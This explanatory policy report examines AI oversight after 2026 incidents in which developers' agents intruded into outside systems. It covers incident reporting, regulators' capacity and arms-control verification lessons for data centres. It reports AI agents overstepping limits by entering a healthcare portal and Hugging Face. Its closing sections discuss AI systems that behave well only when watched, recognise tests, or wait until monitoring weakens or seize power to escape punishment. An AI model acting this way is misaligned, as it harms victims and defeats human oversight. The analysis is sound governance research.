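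Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the public learnt of the breach about two weeks after the email, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it at the United Nations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had since learnt that it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed it in nearly three months.

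Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. According to Zhang, an investigation by outside security experts found that OpenAI staff had seen abnormal communication between agents as early as May but let the training continue. If that is right, OpenAI noticed a warning in time but failed to respond properly.

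Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek reports that an error by an outside testing partner had left the models connected to the real internet. The tests went back to April, so the oldest intrusion may have gone unreported for about three months. Outside testers therefore do not guarantee early detection.

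Hugging Face's announcement also led to the discovery of other incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its training records after the attack on Hugging Face, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If Hugging Face had been as slow to notice as Services Australia, OpenAI might have started its review much later. The known cases are a poor guide to how many intrusions remain undiscovered, because they come from companies that looked for intrusions and disclosed them.

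No public body could afford to repeat OpenAI's search on its own. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised processors. CAISI's 2024 budget would cover about 20 days of this. OpenAI is checking records back to November 2025. An outsider who did not know how the company had set up each test would find the work harder.

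OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents to the EU, as the AI Act requires. Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Developers cannot report intrusions they have not noticed, even when the law requires them to report.

### What each body lacks most

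The AI Office has too few specialists, but a shortage of independent information limits it more. It missed the Medicare breach because the breach was outside Europe and no one in Brussels could see OpenAI's training records, not because its staff were busy. Testing the model through an API would not have helped much, since such a test measures what a model can do, not what its agents did in June. With more staff, the AI Office could read the companies' replies faster and ask better questions, but it would still depend on developers for the answers. If courts accept a broad research exemption, a lack of legal authority will limit the Office more than the lack of information.

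AISI mainly lacks authority. It has money, technical staff and good relations with developers, but it cannot delay a release or compel a company to submit a model. Doubling its budget would improve its tests but would not give it either power. CAISI is probably limited more by money at present, because large developers have been willing to work with it and it has far fewer staff than AISI. If one of those developers refused, CAISI would also lack the authority to compel it.

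The Illinois auditors will have a legal right of access, so their weak point is likely to be independence. The auditors under the White House accord lack backing, since nobody has to act on what they find. Paying auditors more would not solve either problem, and it might make the first one worse, because an auditor has more to lose by offending a client that pays well.

### The case for a few experts with good access

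Touzet argues that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. If the 38 people in the AI safety team were split evenly among five developers, seven or eight would watch each one. By comparison, a field agent enforcing American chip controls has about 23 open cases. Large developers, like other established companies, are also easier to punish than smugglers.

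AI developers employ thousands of people who might report a problem. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which gives inspectors a common standard to check them against. Meta has refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

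A small team could check a developer's work by sampling its records, much as nuclear inspectors do, and would be far more likely to find problems if it knew where to look. Suppose a developer has records of a million agent runs and has missed or concealed intrusions in 100 of them. If inspectors examine 1,000 runs at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. If all 100 are among 20,000 runs in which the agent could reach the internet, and inspectors draw their 1,000 at random from that group, the chance rises to over 99 per cent.

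Focusing on the leading developers and a few risks has drawbacks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that the Commission should not choose what to examine based on headlines or devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control. A developer just outside the leading group might also expect nobody to check it. But the most capable models probably carry the greatest cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks, and a team this small cannot watch every developer closely.

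### The case that oversight depends on disclosure

In the sampling example, the inspectors rely on the developer for a complete list of the runs that could reach the internet. If an engineer has mislabelled a test as isolated, as seems to have happened in effect with Anthropic's models, the test's records will not be in the group the inspectors sample. The inspectors would find nothing wrong, and both they and the developer might believe the result.

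An open letter to European leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes a similar argument about the law. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about how much computing power they use and how their models performed in tests. Both checks would be useful, but neither would show whether an agent had entered someone else's system.

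Developers also have some reason to stay silent. Suppose a developer finds an intrusion that the victim has missed, and there is a one in ten chance that someone else will discover it. On average, silence will do the company less harm than reporting, unless being caught hiding the intrusion would be more than ten times as damaging as the legal fees, delays and embarrassment of reporting it. Companies do not always act on this calculation. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach when it might have got away with saying nothing, although by then it had already promised a wider review and Hugging Face had made OpenAI's agents front-page news.

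This suggests punishing concealment and late reports much more heavily than incidents a developer reports promptly. A large fine for a promptly reported incident would penalise developers for being honest and could leave the AI Office with fewer reports. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days.

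Mandatory reporting would work better if outsiders could catch some of the intrusions that developers leave out of their reports. Victims are the obvious source, as Hugging Face showed, but they would need to know that an AI agent was responsible and whose it was. Developers could give their agents' internet traffic a signature that other organisations can recognise. A regulator could then compare victims' reports with developers' reports, much as the Danish tax authority does with wages. This would not catch an agent whose traffic left the developer's network by an unmonitored route, and small organisations with poor security would still miss a lot. But it would give a regulator with few staff at least one source of information independent of the company it is checking.

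## How far arms control experience applies to AI

Regulators who rely on AI developers' own reports have to check a party that controls most of the evidence, a problem arms control negotiators have worked on for decades. Researchers have begun to ask which of the negotiators' solutions would work for data centres and AI models, and some have counted the provisions in past treaties.

### What the treaty data can support

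Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817 (Alva Myrdal Centre, *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*). In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days searching the data for lessons about AI in an online research sprint (Alva Myrdal Centre, *AMC Data*). Their results are quick counts and need cautious reading.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, outsiders have access and can confirm what a state reports. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, the parties can only raise concerns with one another, and at the bottom there is no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent were at the bottom, more than at any other level. They also counted 17 new agreements with verification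 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

The 40 per cent is a share of agreements, although the team calls it a share of weapons in one heading, so a minor nineteenth-century convention counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States may also monitor each other under an agreement that doesn't provide for it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of the 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic weapons, which had no verification methods of its own but mostly overlapped with an older treaty that had many. The oversight levels reflect what treaties provide for, not whether anyone broke them, so they can't show that agreements without oversight were violated more often.

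*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Leklem and Maheshwari, counts 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In some, the parties inspect each other. In others, an institution inspects them, either one the treaty created or an existing one such as the IAEA. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at 8 to 9 times the rate that parties did when inspecting each other.

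This ratio rests on few cases. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) uses the same 99 mechanisms, though it assigns them to 31 agreements. Its percentages imply that institutions ran 21 of the mechanisms (3 of the 61 bilateral ones and 18 of the 38 multilateral ones) and that the parties inspected each other in the remaining 78. If 7 of the 21 and 3 of the 78 used remote monitoring, for instance, the ratio would be 8.7, and a fourth case among the 78 would cut it to 6.5.

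The ratio also seems to leave out satellites, which the superpowers relied on to watch each other. All ten clauses in the data that protect satellite surveillance from interference are in bilateral treaties. Permanent organisations probably install more cameras because they have permanent staff to run them and many similar sites to watch. This fits the IAEA's experience that remote monitoring saves inspectors' time, but it is not evidence that cameras deter anyone.

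A weapon's danger alone does not seem to produce strong inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scores agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors can look and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team chose how to weight these features, so small differences mean little, but a gap this wide would probably remain under other weightings. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, because each superpower wanted rigorous checks on the other and could demand them. A high score does not guarantee that a treaty will last, since the treaty on intermediate-range missiles scored 54 and still collapsed.

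### A good record with few tests

Baker reviewed how well verification had worked in practice under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system that states widely adopted has had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most seriously when the IAEA concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones.

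However, few governments have tested the strongest monitoring systems by trying to evade them. Baker calls the IAEA's Additional Protocol nearly untested as a way of exposing secret weapons work, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued such work while applying it. The agency is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol had undeclared nuclear activities. The global network for monitoring nuclear tests, which has about 300 sensors, detected all six of North Korea's known tests, but North Korea announced them and was presumably not trying to hide them.

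Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main obstacles to verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than ones states have already overcome for nuclear weapons. Engineers would need ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly after a scare, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. By his rough estimate, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. States might still pay late, as the IAEA's largest members do even though its budget is affordable.

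AI oversight staff would probably cost more than nuclear inspectors. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred specialists paid at the bottom of the industry range would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million for a hundred paid at the top of the inspectors' range.

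### Proposals for chips, data centres and staff

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked out how rivals such as the United States and China could check each other. Their simplest proposal needs no new technology. Governments would declare their data centres and register the AI chips in them. Inspectors would visit, check that a random sample of the chips was there, and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Scher and Thiergart thought that chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away.

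Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. A data centre's operator could show that it is not training a forbidden model by accounting for all its chips' working hours and letting inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. Another proposal would restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to help train a large model.

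Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Access may also matter more than the number of inspectors, as it did in Iraq in the 1980s.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One layer relies on security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The human layers need relatively little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

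Suppose each layer has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation. If the layers are independent, three of them have a 66 per cent chance of exposing it and six have an 88 per cent chance. But a government can weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying together by giving a secret project to a few loyal and isolated engineers, so the combined chance from these three human layers may be much lower than 66 per cent.

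In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. All these proposals are mainly about detecting violations, and Scher and Thiergart explicitly leave enforcement aside. The history of arms control suggests that an agreement between great powers is most likely to fail when states must respond to a violation.

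### Where AI differs from weapons

Sarin has no civilian use, as Leklem and Maheshwari point out, whereas the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin where there should be none is enough to establish a violation, but inspectors who find 10,000 chips running still have to work out what the chips are doing and sometimes judge whether the resulting model is dangerous.

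AI also changes faster than inspection rules usually do. Leklem and Maheshwari put AI's cycle of change at 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997. Suppose a treaty bans any training run that uses at least as much computing as a dangerous model needs today. If better methods halve that amount every year, a developer could build an equally dangerous model three years later with an eighth of the computing, and inspectors would correctly report that the developer had complied.

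Late detection is a bigger problem for software than for missiles. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. The deterrence condition assumes that a punished violator forfeits its gain. If the violator keeps the gain, its expected return is g − pbr × L, and the threshold for pbr rises from g / (g + L) to g / L. For a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

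The small number of leading developers makes enforcement swamping less likely. If five developers broke a rule at once and a regulator could punish only two, each would still face a 40 per cent risk of punishment. But because there are so few, each matters a great deal to its own government, which may protect it as permanent members of the Security Council protect their allies. Swamping could also occur within a single developer, which can run a very large number of AI agents, each of which may set off alarms that somebody has to investigate.

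Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, found no sign that demanding verification discourages states from ratifying the arms control treaties they have signed. They suspect that domestic politics explains most failures to ratify, though their data can't show it. They warn that the finding on verification may not hold for AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

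Automated monitoring could make violations cheaper to detect, since software that monitors one data centre can monitor twenty for little more money, but it cannot make a government punish its own leading company. Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron. This would remove one political obstacle to detection but would not remove the obstacles to punishment.

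### Transparency and security

A government may refuse inspections even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. An agreement needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of transparency meets both requirements.

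Their model starts with a monitoring state that has only its own satellites and spies. In each period, the other state can pay k for a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. Success always becomes known and is worth G more to the cheat than the punishment it would otherwise face. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. S is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward once it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount for later periods, a deal is possible if

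[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 3, and τ must be at least 0.22. If satellites and spies would detect only one failed attempt in ten (τ = 0.1), no deal is possible without inspections. Inspectors might raise τ to 0.3, but if they also learn where to aim missiles, the inspected state may be safer without a deal.

The more a state could gain by cheating, the more transparency an agreement needs. If the gain, G, were 80, transparency, τ, would have to be 0.67. The same could be true of AI agreements. Daley's proposal depends on neither side expecting a small lead to last, and he accepts that a country expecting a decisive advantage would have little incentive to join.

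Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the cases matter, though they are not a random sample.

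Data centres may be harder than missile bases to inspect without exposing secrets. To check a training run, inspectors might need to know how the chips connect, how busy they are and what the run involves. Daley argues that inspectors could learn from this how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. Better software lets inspectors do their job with less data, but it also helps them infer more secrets from the data they have, including records stored years earlier. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive access.

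Test ban negotiators had a similar argument in 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

Inspectors can sometimes answer a narrow question without seeing anything else. Under American and Russian arms treaties, for example, they counted the warheads on missiles while the warheads stayed under soft covers. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a data centre trusted by both sides would check secret models without exposing their contents. Daley considers it unproven that such filtering of information would work against a determined state. Counting covered warheads is also much simpler than finding out what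 a model can do.

### An inspectorate for 20 data centres

Suppose a treaty covers 20 large data centres and requires developers to declare every large training run. An undeclared run takes three months and would earn a developer $300 million. If the authorities punish the developer, it forfeits that gain and loses a further $1.7 billion, so the deterrence threshold is 300/2,000, or 0.15.

The inspectorate visits 10 of 20 sites each quarter, chosen at random. When it visits a site with an undeclared run, it recognises the run four times in five, and it can expect its backers to punish half of what it finds. A budget cut reduces the visits to seven, so the inspectorate installs power meters at all 20 sites. The meters flag 60 per cent of undeclared runs and produce about two false alarms a quarter. Inspectors visit every flagged site and choose the sites for their remaining visits at random.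 Later, the most powerful backer decides to protect its own developers, and only one finding in ten leads to punishment.

| Situation | p | b | r | Chance of punishment | Above 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visits a quarter | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Seven visits | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.14 | No |
| Seven visits and power meters | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 | Yes |
| The same after the loss of backing | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 | No |
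| All 20 sites visited, no run missed, backing still lost | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |

The meters more than make up for the budget cut, but neither meters nor inspectors can make up for the loss of backing. In theory a heavier penalty could, but with seven visits and the meters it would have to rise from $1.7 billion to about $5 billion, which is unlikely if the government is already unwilling to impose the smaller amount.

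A developer might split the run among four of the 20 sites to avoid detection, but even with seven random visits and no meters, inspectors would reach at least one of the four 85 per cent of the time. Splitting the run lowers the chance of detection only if inspectors recognise a quarter of a run on fewer than about 22 per cent of their visits, compared with 80 per cent for a whole one. Undeclared sites are a greater danger, and Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to monitor even fairly small data centres because developers can combine them.

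### Deterring developers and restraining AI systems

The people who run companies and governments can expect to lose money, office or freedom if they break a rule. But AI systems, such as the agents that entered other organisations' computers in 2026, could be deterred only if they had stable aims, beliefs about the chance of detection that affected what they did, and something to lose.

A threat deters by making a violation a worse way to achieve an aim. If an AI system's aims shift with the wording of its instructions, a threat that worked during one task may have no effect on the next. Punishing one system also won't deter others unless they learn of it. A developer can retrain a system that misbehaves, but successful retraining changes what the system tends to do, whereas deterrence would leave its aim unchanged and make the violation not worth committing.

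Developers can tell a system that they are monitoring it, and it may believe them. But a system that obeys a rule only because it expects to be caught will, like a smuggler, break the rule wherever it thinks it will go undetected. For AI, this also makes tests less informative, because a system that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards.

It's also unclear what an AI system could lose. It has no money to pay a fine, and shutting it down is a penalty only if it needs to keep running to achieve its aim. A system has little to lose if it would stop at the end of its task anyway, or if identical copies will carry on the same work. Such a system would be deterred only if punishment were certain.

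Some AI systems may be deterrable. They learn from human writing and might respond to warnings much as people do, though later systems might not. A highly capable system with lasting aims of its own would also have a reason to avoid being shut down, but it would have the same reason to wait until monitoring was weak before breaking the rules. If it could gain enough power to prevent people from punishing it, it would have almost no chance of being punished for the violation that mattered most.

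Developers could instead try to build systems that refuse to break agreements even when no one is watching. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Until someone can show that it works, people have to rely largely on prevention, which means limiting what a system can reach, requiring approval for irreversible actions, and keeping the ability to stop it. A system without internet access can't attack a hospital online, whatever its aims. But an engineer may connect a system by mistake, and tight restrictions make a system less useful to customers.

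Governments can still deter developers from skipping these precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious incident from 10 to 5 per cent. If a regulator acts only after incidents, and detects and punishes half of them, the penalty must be at least $200 million to make the precaution worth paying for. If inspectors check for the precaution itself, and the regulator punishes half of the developers that skip it each year, a $10 million penalty is enough. These checks require access to a company before an incident, which the British and American AI institutes have only when a developer agrees.
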